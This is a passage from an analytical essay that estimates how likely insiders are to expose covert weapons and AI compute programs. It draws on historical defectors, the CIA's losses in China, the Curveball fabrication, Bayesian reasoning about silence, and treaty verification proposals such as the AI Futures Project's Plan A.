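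Others have argued that repression leads more people to inform. Portnoy cites two writers of the early 1960s, Pool and Bowen, who expected many more people to report violations in the Soviet system than in the West. Bowen thought that some researchers in any country put their curiosity, or their loyalty to science, above the state's authority. A government could try to staff its laboratories with fanatical patriots, but he believed that fanatics were rarely creative. He accepted that fear might keep the other researchers quiet. Portnoy added that Soviet citizens were used to helping enforce the law, through volunteer guards and neighborhood courts, so reporting a violation would not have seemed strange to them.

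Open societies can also keep secrets when the staff approve of the work. Israeli scientists could travel, yet almost three decades passed between the start of construction at Dimona and Vanunu's disclosure to a newspaper. The secret arms production in Weimar Germany and in Palestine that Melman described relied mainly on shared conviction rather than terror. If approval matters more than fear, *m* for a closed state could be close to 1, or even above it.

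In 1960, a scientist asked the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev whether he would let his whole population report violations to an international agency. Khrushchev said he would sign such a proposal at any time. No government tested the offer, and a leader who expected no reports could safely make it.

The two sides disagree about whether repression frightens insiders more than it angers them. Both effects could be strong at different times, with resentful insiders keeping quiet while the police are in control and talking once that control ends.

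### The record by type of government

The table sorts the nine past programs by type of government, using the middle headcount estimates. The categories are rough. For example, South Africa denied the vote to its black majority, and Taiwan was under martial law until 1987.

| Type of government | Programs | Person-years | Reports | Rate per 100,000 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections and a partly free press | Israel, South Africa | 17,800 | 1 | 6 | 0.1 to 31 |
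| Authoritarian, with many foreign ties | Taiwan, Iran | 8,500 | 1 | 12 | 0.3 to 66 |
| Closed | Soviet Union, Iraq (two programs), Libya, Syria | 46,100 | 4 | 9 | 2 to 22 |

This is weak evidence that closed states leak as much as open ones, because the intervals are wide enough to allow a tenfold difference in either direction and the four reports from closed states came in unusual circumstances. Tinner worked for Libya's supplier, not its government. The two Iraqis came forward after their country lost a war, and Pasechnik defected in 1989, when communist governments were falling across Eastern Europe.

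Insiders in the five closed-state programs worked about 45,000 person-years before their governments lost a war or began to lose control, and none of them is known to have reported. At a rate of 1 report per 10,000 person-years, four or five reports would be expected, and the chance of seeing none would be about 1 percent. Five people, the three Soviet defectors and the two Iraqis, reported in the crisis years that followed. Those years contained about 11,000 person-years, so the rate was about 45 per 100,000 person-years. If the rate had been the same throughout, the chance of all five reports falling in the crisis years would have been less than 1 in 3,000.

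That probability makes the pattern look firmer than it is, because the boundary between normal years and crisis years was drawn after the reports were known. Pasechnik is the most doubtful case, since he defected more than two years before the Soviet Union collapsed. Crises also change several conditions at once. In Iraq, the police lost some of their power, and the arrival of American troops and UN inspectors gave insiders somebody to tell.

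Still, the same insiders seem to have behaved very differently as their governments weakened. The fear argument describes a closed state reasonably well in normal years, and the grievance argument describes what happens when it weakens. Neither Israel nor South Africa provides enough data to show whether open states do better than closed ones in normal years. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, we would expect about two reports from the two programs combined, and there was one.

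### The CIA's sources in China

All of these figures cover known insiders. The main evidence on what happens to recruited sources in a strong closed state comes from China, where the security services began dismantling the CIA's network in late 2010.

Accounts of the CIA's losses in China differ. DW's *China 'killed CIA sources, crippled spying'* (2017) summarizes a *New York Times* report, based on ten unnamed current and former American officials, that China had killed or imprisoned as many as 20 sources by 2012. Axios' *China killed or imprisoned CIA sources to stop US spying* (2017) reports that at least a dozen were killed and that, according to three officials, one was shot in front of his colleagues in a government courtyard. A year later, Foreign Policy's sources put the deaths at around 30 and said that every CIA source China detained in this period was eventually killed. Newstalk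 reports that the losses were comparable to those the American traitors Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen caused in the Soviet Union and Russia.

According to Foreign Policy, the CIA had been talking to new sources through a temporary internet system meant to be separate from the one its trusted sources used. A technical error connected the two, so once Chinese intelligence got into the first, it could reach the second. The CIA had brought the system over from the Middle East, where the online environment was much less hostile. Once they had identified a source, Chinese officers could follow him to his meetings and find others, including some who hardly used the system. Investigators also suspected a former CIA officer, Jerry Chun Shing Lee, and careless spy work, and concluded that a combination of causes was to blame.

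Nobody has published the size of the network, so we can't calculate what share of the sources survived. Several escaped after the CIA mounted rescue operations, and one officer handed out large sums of cash, hoping others could flee.

The case partly supports both sides of the argument. The CIA had recruited dozens of people in one of the world's most closely policed states, and the public knew nothing about them for years. Recruited sources may therefore be much more common in closed states than the nine programs suggest, although none of these people is publicly known to have worked on a covert weapons program. But the Chinese services caught many of these recruits within two years, and one of Foreign Policy's sources said the ministry was "always pulling in the right people."

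The losses also show that the risks to different insiders can be linked, because one faulty system exposed many people at once. Citizen Lab's *Statement on the fatal flaws found in a defunct CIA covert communications system* (2022) notes that Iran reportedly compromised the same system at around the same time, and Lawfare mentions the loss of informants in Beirut in 2011. Several sources in Russia broke off contact with the CIA at about the time of the Chinese arrests. A program that started in China in 2011 would have faced much less risk from recruited sources for several years, however many people it employed. If half of a program's expected reports come through recruitment, losing the network would halve its hazard until the foreign service rebuilt it.

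### AI surveillance and recruitment

The nine programs all began by 2001, before cheap cameras, smartphones and facial recognition made it much easier to track people. The US Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025) describes a 2018 case in which a hacker working for a Mexican drug cartel identified an FBI official at the American embassy in Mexico City, obtained his phone's call and location data, and used the city's cameras to see whom he met. According to the FBI, the cartel used this information to intimidate and sometimes kill potential sources. Some officials at the FBI and CIA call this kind of tracking an "existential" threat to their work.

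Artificial intelligence makes it easier to search the recordings. Mulligan (2026), a former CIA officer now at RAND, explains in *Espionage in Our AI Future* that following a trained intelligence officer used to take several teams with vehicles and many hours of waiting, so only the most capable services could do it regularly. AI systems can pick out suspicious behavior from camera footage, identify a stranger who brushes past a known officer, and direct drones to cover the exits of a building. He expects this to make sloppy work by officers far more dangerous. His article mostly advises intelligence services and does not measure how many sources they have lost.

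AI surveillance probably threatens recruited sources more than insiders who write one letter, because recruited sources have to keep in touch. Suppose the police have a 2 percent chance of noticing each meeting. After ten meetings, there is an 18 percent chance that they have noticed at least one. If AI raises the chance per meeting to 10 percent, the total rises to 65 percent. An engineer who sends a single message takes the risk once, but her employer can use the same tools to monitor 120 staff far more closely than a human security team could.

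Mulligan points out that no surveillance system can investigate everyone who litters, so an intelligence officer can still leave a memory card inside a paper cup that he drops in the street. But a security service can check every cup dropped by someone it already suspects, so officers it hasn't identified will become more valuable. Mulligan also expects AI to help officers persuade sources by suggesting arguments suited to each person's beliefs and personality.

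AI researchers may be unusually open to such approaches. Mulligan writes that many potential sources feel conflicted about their work on AI. Some of them care much less about competition between the United States and China than about the danger AI poses to humanity, and they will want to hear that reporting helps make AI safe. In the decision model, such a person places a high value on exposure, which could partly offset a higher chance of being caught.

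On balance, AI surveillance probably lowers *m* for closed states below the value that past programs suggest. It may also narrow the differences among closed states, because poorer governments can now afford monitoring that only the strongest services could once carry out. Nobody has enough data to estimate the size of either effect.

### Setting the multiplier

With so few cases, estimating each type of government separately gives absurd answers. No known insider reported in a closed state whose government was firmly in power, which would imply a rate of zero. Pooling all the cases gives about 8 per 100,000 for every group and hides the difference between normal years and crises. Partial pooling is a compromise that starts each group's estimate at the overall average and moves it toward the group's own record. The more person-years a group has, the further its estimate moves.

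A simple way to do this is to add one imaginary report and 12,000 imaginary person-years, which together match the average rate, to each group's record:

partly pooled rate = (reports + 1) ÷ (person-years + 12,000)

This method combines a gamma prior of shape 1 with Poisson counts, and the ranges in the table are the middle 95 percent of the resulting distribution. Each multiplier is a partly pooled rate divided by the working rate of 10 per 100,000.

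| Circumstances | Reports | Person-years | Rate per 100,000 | Partly pooled rate | Multiplier | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections and a partly free press | 1 | 17,800 | 6 | 7 | 0.7 | 0.1 to 1.9 |
| Authoritarian, with many foreign ties | 1 | 8,500 | 12 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.1 to 2.7 |
| Closed, firmly in power | 0 | 45,000 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.004 to 0.7 |
| Closed, after defeat or near collapse | 5 | 11,000 | 45 | 26 | 2.6 | 1.0 to 5.1 |

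Using one imaginary report reflects a judgement about how similar governments are. Using three imaginary reports and 36,000 person-years instead raises the multiplier for a closed state firmly in power from 0.2 to 0.4 and lowers the multiplier for a state in crisis from 2.6 to 1.7.

The range for a closed state firmly in power is too narrow, because it assumes that the headcounts and the list of reports are right. The Soviet program supplies three quarters of that group's person-years. If it had 300 witting insiders instead of 2,000, the group would have only about 16,000 person-years, and a true rate as high as 19 per 100,000 could still plausibly have produced no reports. Counting Pasechnik in the normal years raises the multiplier to about 0.35, and two recruited sources who have not yet been revealed would raise it to about 0.5. AI surveillance lowers it. A central value of 0.2 with a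 range of 0.02 to 2 better reflects this uncertainty. For the program with 2,000 insiders over five years, the central estimate is then an 18 percent chance of a report, with a range of 2 to 86 percent.

This range already includes uncertainty about the rate, because the estimate comes from closed states' own records. Adding the tenfold uncertainty in the American rate would count some of that uncertainty twice. Combining the two makes sense only for a kind of government with no past cases, where the analyst has to guess *m* from penalties, travel and the other conditions.

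A single multiplier also hides the importance of rare crises. Suppose a closed state has a 5 percent chance each year of being in a crisis like those in Iraq and the Soviet Union. For a program with 2,000 witting insiders, the expected number of reports would be 0.04 in a normal year and about 0.5 in a crisis year. The long-run average would be roughly 0.064 reports a year, with about two fifths coming from crisis years. A government can mostly ignore this risk if it needs to hide a program for only two or three years, but not if it needs to hide it for decades.

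## From a report to detection, and what silence shows

An insider's report exposes a program only if it reaches somebody who can act on it, that person believes it, and investigators can confirm it. Suppose that 60 percent of reports like the engineer's letter reach the inspectorate, that inspectors believe half of those that arrive, and that they can confirm two thirds of those they believe. One report in five then leads to detection:

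effective rate = *p* × chance of arriving × chance of being believed × chance of confirmation

If *p* is 1 in 10,000, the effective rate is 2 in 100,000. The five-year chance of detecting the enrichment plant this way falls from 6 percent to 1.2 percent, and an even chance of detection requires about 35,000 person-years instead of 6,900.

The one-in-five discount is meant for rates that count attempts, such as survey answers. The working rate of 1 in 10,000 comes mostly from leaks that agencies noticed and frauds that came to light. The rate from the nine past weapons programs also counts insiders who reached a foreign government, an army or a newspaper. Cutting those rates to a fifth would apply part of the discount twice. If 1 in 10,000 is already the rate of successful reports and one in five succeeds, insiders must be trying at about five times that rate.

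### Getting an answer

Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a Soviet military research institute, approached the Americans seven times before the CIA spoke to him. *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* (Royden, 2003) describes how Tolkachev walked up to the agency's Moscow chief at a petrol station in January 1977 and left a note on the car seat. CIA headquarters forbade a reply because the KGB often sent false volunteers to identify American officers, and because the new Secretary of State was about to visit Moscow.

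Tolkachev tried three more times by May. He gave no details about himself because he worried about who might read his letters, so the CIA had nothing to check. In December he added two typed pages on the electronics of a Soviet aircraft. Headquarters still refused until February 1978, after the Pentagon happened to ask for intelligence on that subject and Tolkachev had made a sixth approach. On his seventh approach he handed over a note in which he gave his name and address and said he would give up if nobody answered. An officer telephoned him four days later.

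He went on to supply weapons data for years, and his first large delivery matched what the Americans already knew from photographs and intercepted communications. Most insiders would probably have stopped trying sooner. Even for those who persist, if it takes a year to get an answer, only the first four years of a five-year program can produce a report in time, and the chance for the enrichment plant falls from 5.8 to 4.7 percent.

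Repeated refusals shouldn't make the next attempt look worse. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026), a formal model of how assessors in Britain's health service weigh reports, gives an earlier refusal a likelihood ratio of one if the assessor knows it was only a refusal. A likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing some evidence if a claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false, so evidence with a ratio of one should leave the assessor's opinion unchanged.

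An agency that believes a report may still choose to do nothing. According to *How the Netherlands made it possible to create the Islamic nuclear bomb* (2016), an article from the Dutch Socialist Party, Frits Veerman told the Dutch secret service in the 1970s that his Amsterdam colleague A. Q. Khan was spying for Pakistan. The service already knew, but the CIA had asked it not to intervene, as the former prime minister Ruud Lubbers explained in 2005. The authorities instead jailed Veerman and questioned him for three days. This was a failure to respond, since outsiders had already detected Khan's spying. But a potential reporter who hears such a story has good reason to keep quiet.

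A treaty could improve the odds at each step. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note that ordinary encryption does little to protect an employee if the state has tampered with their computer or a camera can see their screen. They propose that inspectors run a secure office near the workplace and that the government regularly send staff there for visits of equal length, so that a visit doesn't identify anyone as a whistleblower. The government could send impostors, but any impostor could report the deception.

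Baker and colleagues also suggest letting employees check their government's declarations about their own work. An engineer who has never heard of a violation might notice a false declaration, and her report would give inspectors something specific to check. A vaguer report can be hard to confirm, especially when the program leaves little physical trace. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that chips and data centers are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint, and that such research needs relatively few chips. Inspectors can look for uranium particles in a fertilizer factory, but they might find nothing after a true report about a small AI research project.

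### Curveball

Two decades after the CIA was slow to accept a real insider in Moscow, American intelligence agencies accepted a fabricator. In early 2000 an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who had moved to Germany began telling its foreign intelligence service, the BND, that Iraq was making germ weapons in trucks. The BND passed his claims to the Americans but would not let them question him.

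An American military office circulated almost 100 of his reports without checking who he was, because it regarded that as the analysts' job. The analysts checked whether his descriptions were technically plausible and found that they were. Satellite images showed a wall across the path he said the trucks used, but analysts suggested Iraq might have put up a temporary structure to deceive the satellites. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that some of his behavior was typical of fabricators.

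In October 2002 the agencies nevertheless stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. Secretary of State Colin Powell repeated the claim to the United Nations Security Council the following February. The National Security Archive notes that both major official American investigations traced the claim mainly to information the CIA had obtained indirectly from Curveball.

After the invasion, travel records placed the engineer, Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, outside Iraq in 1998, when he claimed to have been present at a fatal accident in a germ plant. The people he named as the project's designers did not know him. The CIA withdrew his reports in May 2004. He later admitted inventing all the crucial evidence (RNZ, *US source admits lying over Iraq's WMDs*, 2012) and said he had seen a chance to topple Saddam Hussein's regime (Fox News, *Iraqi defector admits lying about WMD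 to topple Saddam Hussein*). CIA investigators suspected he had wanted permanent asylum.

An honest insider might also want asylum or the end of a dictatorship. In the decision model, both motives make reporting more attractive, so they increase true and false reports alike. But a fabricator who already lives abroad faces almost none of the risks that keep an honest insider silent. An inspectorate that offers asylum and a large reward should therefore expect false reports to rise along with true ones, perhaps faster.

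The agencies that received al-Janabi's claims were also eager to believe him. Before 1991, American analysts had badly underestimated Iraq's germ program, and they did not want to do so again. Fox News reports that al-Janabi went back on his story when the BND confronted him with his former boss's denials, but the BND kept taking him seriously. Western governments had made the opposite mistake in the 1980s, when they had a strong hint of the Soviet biological program and did little about it.

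### Missed programs and false alarms

An inspectorate can reject more fabricators by demanding more proof, but it will also turn away more honest insiders. Suppose it watches 100 suspicious sites, 20 of which hide a program. Each of those 20 has a 32 percent chance that an insider reports it within five years, and each of the other 80 has a 20 percent chance that somebody invents a report. The table compares three standards of proof, using assumed acceptance rates.

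| Standard | True reports accepted | False reports accepted | Programs exposed | False alarms | Share of accepted reports that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 95% | 50% | 6.1 | 8.0 | 43% |
| Moderate | 70% | 10% | 4.5 | 1.6 | 74% |
| Strict | 30% | 1% | 1.9 | 0.2 | 92% |

Even the lenient inspectorate misses about 14 of the 20 programs, because nobody reports most of them.

A government can deliberately make this problem worse. Orleans (2025), in *Beautiful in Another Context*, describes Aleksandr Zhomov, a KGB officer who posed as a volunteer to the CIA from 1987. He handed over documents describing a KGB plan to send so many false volunteers that the CIA would have no time for real ones. The KGB then spent months sending volunteers who matched his descriptions, which made him look reliable. If a hostile government tripled the number of invented reports in the table, only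 about half of all reports that passed the moderate standard would be true.

The CIA made both kinds of error. Orleans recounts that James Angleton, its counterintelligence chief until 1974, treated nearly all Soviet volunteers as likely provocations, which paralysed work against the Soviet bloc. In the 1980s, Soviet, East German and Cuban double agents badly deceived the agency.

How much proof to demand depends on what the inspectorate will do with the report. If *F* is the harm from acting on a false report and *M* is the harm from ignoring a true one, acting makes sense when the chance that the report is true exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*). An unneeded inspection might do a tenth as much harm as a missed weapons program, so any chance above about 9 percent would justify one. An unneeded war might do at least as much harm as the missed program, so the chance would have to be over 50 percent.

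Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe responses to ambiguous findings, starting with a request for clarification and a focused investigation. More intrusive checks could follow, and in extreme cases a temporary shutdown of computing clusters. An investigation also helps correct a false report. Suppose a report passes the moderate standard, so it has a 74 percent chance of being true, and inspectors who would find a real program 80 percent of the time visit the site. If they find nothing, the chance falls to 36 percent.

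Baker and colleagues would pay rewards only for allegations that inspectors independently confirm. That should discourage people from inventing reports for money, but it would not have stopped a man who wanted to bring down a government.

### What silence shows

In the Iraqi case, analysts also misread the lack of evidence. The CIA wrote to a senior policymaker that years of fruitless searches by UN inspectors indicated that the germ trucks were well hidden. The inspectors would also have found nothing if the trucks did not exist. Unless the searches had no chance of finding real trucks, their failure should have made the analysts at least slightly less confident that the trucks existed.

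Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the size of the change. Let *π* be the probability, before considering reports, that a rival has a covert program. Let *s* be the chance that a real program would by now have produced a report that got through. If nobody has reported, the probability becomes:

*π*(1 − *s*) ÷ [*π*(1 − *s*) + 1 − *π*]

Suppose *π* is 20 percent and *s* is 32 percent. Of 1,000 rivals like this one, 200 would have a program, and 136 of those programs would stay unreported. The other 800 would be silent because they have nothing to report. So 136 of the 936 silent rivals, or about 15 percent, have a program. Five years of silence has lowered the estimate by only about five percentage points.

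The table gives the revised probability for other starting points.

| Initial probability of a program | *s* = 5% | *s* = 32% | *s* = 63% | *s* = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8% | 3.5% | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 19% | 15% | 8.5% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 49% | 40% | 27% | 4.8% |

Baker and colleagues give 90 percent as an example of the confidence in compliance that verification might achieve. If the initial suspicion that a program exists is 20 percent, silence justifies that confidence only if a real program would have had at least a 56 percent chance of exposure. For 99 percent confidence, the chance would have to be at least 96 percent.

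Silence is also stronger evidence against large programs than against small ones. Suppose the 20 percent suspicion is split evenly between a program with 2,000 witting insiders and a centrifuge plant with 50. At a rate of 1 report per 10,000 insiders per year, the large program has a 63 percent chance of a report within five years and the small plant has a 2.5 percent chance. After five silent years, the probability of the large program falls from 10 percent to 4 percent, and the probability of the small plant rises slightly, from 10 percent to 10.4 percent. A government that expects its rivals to reason this way therefore has a good reason to build the small plant instead of the large program.

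The public can conclude less from a lack of news reports than a government with good spies can, because an intelligence service may have a source inside the program and keep him secret.

### An uncertain reporting rate

Calculating *s* requires a value for *p*, and the evidence allows a wide range. Suppose a program has 1,000 witting insiders for five years, or 5,000 person-years. An analyst thinks that *p*, counting only reports that get through, is between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. She considers each order of magnitude equally likely, so she gives the range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 the same weight as the range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.

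| Range for *p* | Weight | Average chance of a report in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | One third | 2% |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | One third | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | One third | 76% |
| All | | 32% |

The average value of *p* across the whole range is 1.4 in 10,000, which gives a 51 percent chance of a report in the basic formula, well above the correct 32 percent. The top third of the range supplies 90 percent of that average, and *p* falls below the average 72 percent of the time. Very high values of *p* produce extra reports, but reports after the first don't raise the chance of getting at least one. Using the middle of the range, 3 in 100,000, gives 15 percent, which is too low.

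The error also affects what an analyst infers from silence. An analyst who began with a 20 percent suspicion and used the 51 percent figure would lower that suspicion to 11 percent after five years of silence, when the correct figure is 15 percent.

Uncertainty about *p* also makes further silence less informative. If *p* were known and gave a 32 percent chance of a report in five years, the chance over ten years would be 53 percent. With the uncertain *p*, it is only 42 percent. If a program exists and nobody has reported it for five years, its insiders are probably less likely to talk than average, and the chance of a report in the next five years is about 15 percent. Uncertainty also reduces the effect of headcount. A program with 10,000 insiders would have a 98 percent chance of exposure if *p* were known, but 64 percent with the uncertain *p*.

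### One rate for the whole program

A general version of this calculation describes the uncertainty about *p* with a gamma distribution, a family of curves for quantities that can't be negative. It has a shape, *a*, and a second number, *b*, measured in person-years, and its average is *a*/*b*. If *p* were known, the chance of silence over *E* person-years would be exp(−*pE*). Averaging that over the gamma distribution gives the chance of at least one report:

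1 − (*b*/(*b* + *E*))^*a*

An analyst can treat *a* as a number of reports already seen and *b* as the person-years that produced them. After *k* actual reports in *E* person-years, the shape *a* becomes *a* + *k*, and *b* becomes *b* + *E*. The partial pooling of past programs by type of government used this method, starting with one imaginary report in 12,000 imaginary person-years.

With those values, the average rate is 8.3 in 100,000, and a program of 5,000 person-years has a 29 percent chance of a report. If no insider reports in that time, the estimated rate falls to 5.9 in 100,000. If one does, it rises to 11.8 in 100,000, so other reports become more likely. A 95 percent chance of at least one report takes 228,000 person-years, compared with 36,000 if the rate were known to be exactly 8.3 in 100,000. A gamma distribution with *a* = 0.41 and *b* = 2,800 has the same average and spread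 as the analyst's range of 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000. It gives a 34 percent chance of a report, close to the exact figure of 32 percent.

These results depend on the insiders of one program sharing the same unknown rate. They live under the same laws and police, hear the same cover story, and would write to the same inspectorate, so if one of them is unusually unlikely to talk, the others probably are too. If each of the 1,000 insiders instead had a rate drawn separately from the range, the program would almost certainly contain some people with high rates, and the 51 percent figure would be right. The basic formula still worked earlier when insiders differed, because the average rate across the staff was known. Here the analyst doesn't know the average for this staff, and a larger staff doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

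Insiders differ from one another, and so do whole programs. Only the differences between programs lower the chance of a report below what the simple formula gives.

Experiments could narrow the range. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes sting operations in which officials pretend to recruit researchers for a covert project, to catch those willing to join. The officials could also count how many researchers report the offer. This would probably overestimate *p*, because reporting a stranger is much safer than reporting one's own government.

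### Adding satellites and records

Other governments also use sources besides insiders to detect secret programs. If several channels of detection work independently, the chance that all of them miss a program is the product of their separate chances of missing it. Suppose insiders have a 32 percent chance of exposing a program, satellites 50 percent, and records of chip sales 40 percent. All three miss it with probability 0.68 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 20 percent, so the combined chance of detection is about 80 percent. If none of them finds anything, a government that thought a program was 20 percent likely to exist would lower its estimate to about 5 percent.

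The chances of detection through the other channels may be as uncertain as *p*. In their model of nuclear proliferation, Allison and Herzog multiply the rate at which states attempt a secret breakout by the chance that outsiders miss an attempt, then sum the result over future years. They infer a miss rate of about 10 percent for undeclared enrichment from the IAEA's target of a 90 percent chance of detecting significant diversions of nuclear material. But catching a diversion from a site that inspectors already monitor is a different task from finding a plant they don't know about, as Iraq's hidden enrichment program showed. If inspectors have a 90 percent chance of finding a hidden plant, finding nothing lowers a 20 percent suspicion that one exists to 2 percent. If their chance is only 30 percent, the suspicion falls to 15 percent.

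Channels can also fail together. Baker and colleagues describe six "largely independent" layers of verification for AI agreements, but three of them (whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence) rely on people, so a very loyal staff would weaken all three. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that whistleblowing depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices, and that interviews depend on how well accomplices can lie.

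Suppose there is an even chance that the staff are loyal. Each of these three channels has a 5 percent chance of exposing the program if they are and a 59 percent chance if they aren't, for an average of 32 percent. If the channels were independent, the chance that at least one would expose the program would be 69 percent. Because all three depend on the same staff's loyalty, it is 54 percent. If all three caught exactly the same programs, it would be 32 percent.

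Sometimes hiding a program from one channel makes it easier to find through another. A government that builds a plant underground to avoid satellites needs more excavation workers, and some of them will wonder what they are building. The combined chance of detection is then higher than it would be if the two channels were independent. But shrinking the program helps hide it from both satellites and insiders.

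The same care applies to evidence that a program does exist, because multiplying likelihood ratios assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. The American assessment of October 2002 attributed its claim about Iraq's mobile germ factories to multiple sources, but one source, Curveball, had supplied about 100 reports and three others had supplied one each. American intelligence had already judged one of those three to be a fabricator, but nobody withdrew his report, and analysts used it again. If each source tripled the odds that the factories existed, four independent and honest sources would raise a probability of 20 percent to 95 percent, while a single one would raise it to 43 percent.

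## Estimates for a hidden AI compute program

Satellites and inspectors have less to find in an AI program than in an enrichment plant, and chips are the most traceable thing an AI program needs. Most published estimates of what a government could hide are therefore based on counts of chips rather than people.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of methods for verifying and enforcing AI agreements, uses production figures to estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. Of the 20.2 million AI chips it counts, 15.7 million have a known corporate owner. Investigators could probably trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million chips, or 5 percent of production, unaccounted for. A hidden cluster can't be much larger than that, and the real limit is probably lower because one government is unlikely to have collected every missing chip.

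That limit is 100 times the size of the 10,000-chip program whose staff were counted earlier. The survey concludes that nobody can confidently rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding the larger one would be difficult. The chance of finding such a facility depends heavily on which methods the searchers are allowed to use. A state can use some methods alone, but others need access to a rival's airspace or help from its power companies. The survey treats whistleblower programs as a complement to these methods. It also mentions monitoring where AI researchers work, a modern version of Rotblat's register of specialists.

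Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, which is about 45 percent of the median and less than a fifth of the upper figure. Outsiders can therefore be fairly sure that hundreds of thousands of chips were smuggled in, but they don't know where most of them are. The smuggling is not evidence of a secret state project, since many buyers may be companies that want more computing power, but such a project could use these chips.

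A government that could hide only small data centers could still run a large program, because improvements in distributed training let many sites work together. It could spread 100,000 chips over 100 sites that each draw about 1.5 megawatts. Partly for this reason, some verification researchers would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centers. Splitting the program would require more guards and technicians, but few of them would need to know its purpose.

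### What insiders can add

Three of the six verification layers in the 2025 report by Baker and colleagues rely on security features built into chips or monitoring devices attached to them. These layers make it harder to divert declared chips, but they do little to find a program that runs on undeclared ones, because a monitoring device can check only a chip that inspectors can reach. Detecting a hidden program therefore depends mostly on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence.

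The proposed plan for regular staff visits to a secure inspectors' office doesn't cover a site that is entirely secret, because inspectors can't schedule visits from staff at a site they don't know about. The plan would work better if the government hid its program inside a declared AI company, because some of the people who knew about the program would already be on the visiting list.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* judges AI research harder to detect than past weapons programs. It proposes that intelligence agencies start by identifying the people and organizations most likely to do forbidden research, and that they run sting operations against researchers and against chip owners willing to sell to a covert project. It also proposes that world leaders publicly declare covert AI development a serious offense, even for someone acting on a superior's orders. After such a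 declaration, more of the staff would know that their work was illegal. That would also make them accomplices, who might keep quiet to protect themselves unless the treaty offered them immunity.

Existing whistleblower law mostly covers cases where a firm hides something from its own government. Richter and Kusner note that the European Union's AI Act extends whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of it, and they expect employees and contractors to see many AI risks before any regulator does. In the 30 cases Beri and Baker studied, whistleblowers tended over time to turn to outsiders who were more independent. If the government runs the project, no domestic body is independent of it, so an insider has to go straight to a foreigner or a treaty inspectorate.

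### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, published a detailed plan for managing the risk of covert projects. In its scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, which delays superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best human experts at everything) from about 2030 to 2040. The team calls the scenario a recommendation rather than a prediction. The two governments in the scenario do not trust each other, so each needs to know how much compute the other could be hiding.

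*What Is AI 2040* (Hamamoto, 2026), a Japanese AI consultancy's guide to the scenario, describes how the two governments count AI compute. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare them first. Within a year, the governments have accounted for every company that holds more than 0.001 percent of the world's AI compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. About 1 percent of compute sales still can't be traced, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers or owners retired the chips. Satellite images later reveal half of that 1 percent in data centers. The governments offer cash and legal amnesty to anyone who comes forward about the remaining 0.5 percent.

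The amnesty should work best on private hoarders. A smuggler with 3,000 chips can hand them in for payment without fear of prison. An engineer on a project run by her own government can't rely on that government's amnesty, because she would be exposing the officials who offered it. If private owners come forward and state projects don't, any chips still missing are more likely to belong to a state.

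The team estimated that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (an 80 percent interval) without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation." This assumes that China began a competent effort a year before the deal and that the United States carried out its side of the plan competently. The median estimate, which does not account for later detection, was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. That many H100 chips would draw more than 2,000 megawatts, though newer chips would need less power for the same compute. In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029.

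These shares are smaller than the 5 percent that *How to Catch a GPU* leaves unaccounted for, probably because a treaty would add declarations and inspectors. The number of hidden chips is still larger than a government could have today, because growth in production gives the scenario's world more than ten times as much compute.

Plan A depends more on leaving any covert project with too few chips to compete than on finding every chip. If half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents go to AI research, a covert project with 500,000 has 0.5 percent as much compute as the projects it is trying to overtake. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing a podcast on the plan, report that about 99 percent of AI compute sits in large data centers that governments could declare, and that a covert project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace. In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander,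 a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, puts the traceable share of existing chips at 98.5 percent. He says the team calculated that a government with the other 1.5 percent would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage.

Insiders would therefore have ten years or more to expose the project, not three. The team also considered a scenario with a Chinese project beneath a hydroelectric dam and concluded that it would probably fail. In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, its list of research still to do, the team says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

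### Objections to Plan A

Some critics think covert projects are a smaller problem than the team believes. One reader, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, argued for destroying the factories that make advanced chips instead. He thought that in a world that serious about AI, espionage would be more than 70 percent likely to uncover a covert project, and the other side would then bomb it. He expected both powers to know this and therefore not to try. He added that most AI chips break after about five years of use. If so, a project with 500,000 chips would need about 100,000 replacements a year, and its buyers would risk exposure for as long as it ran.

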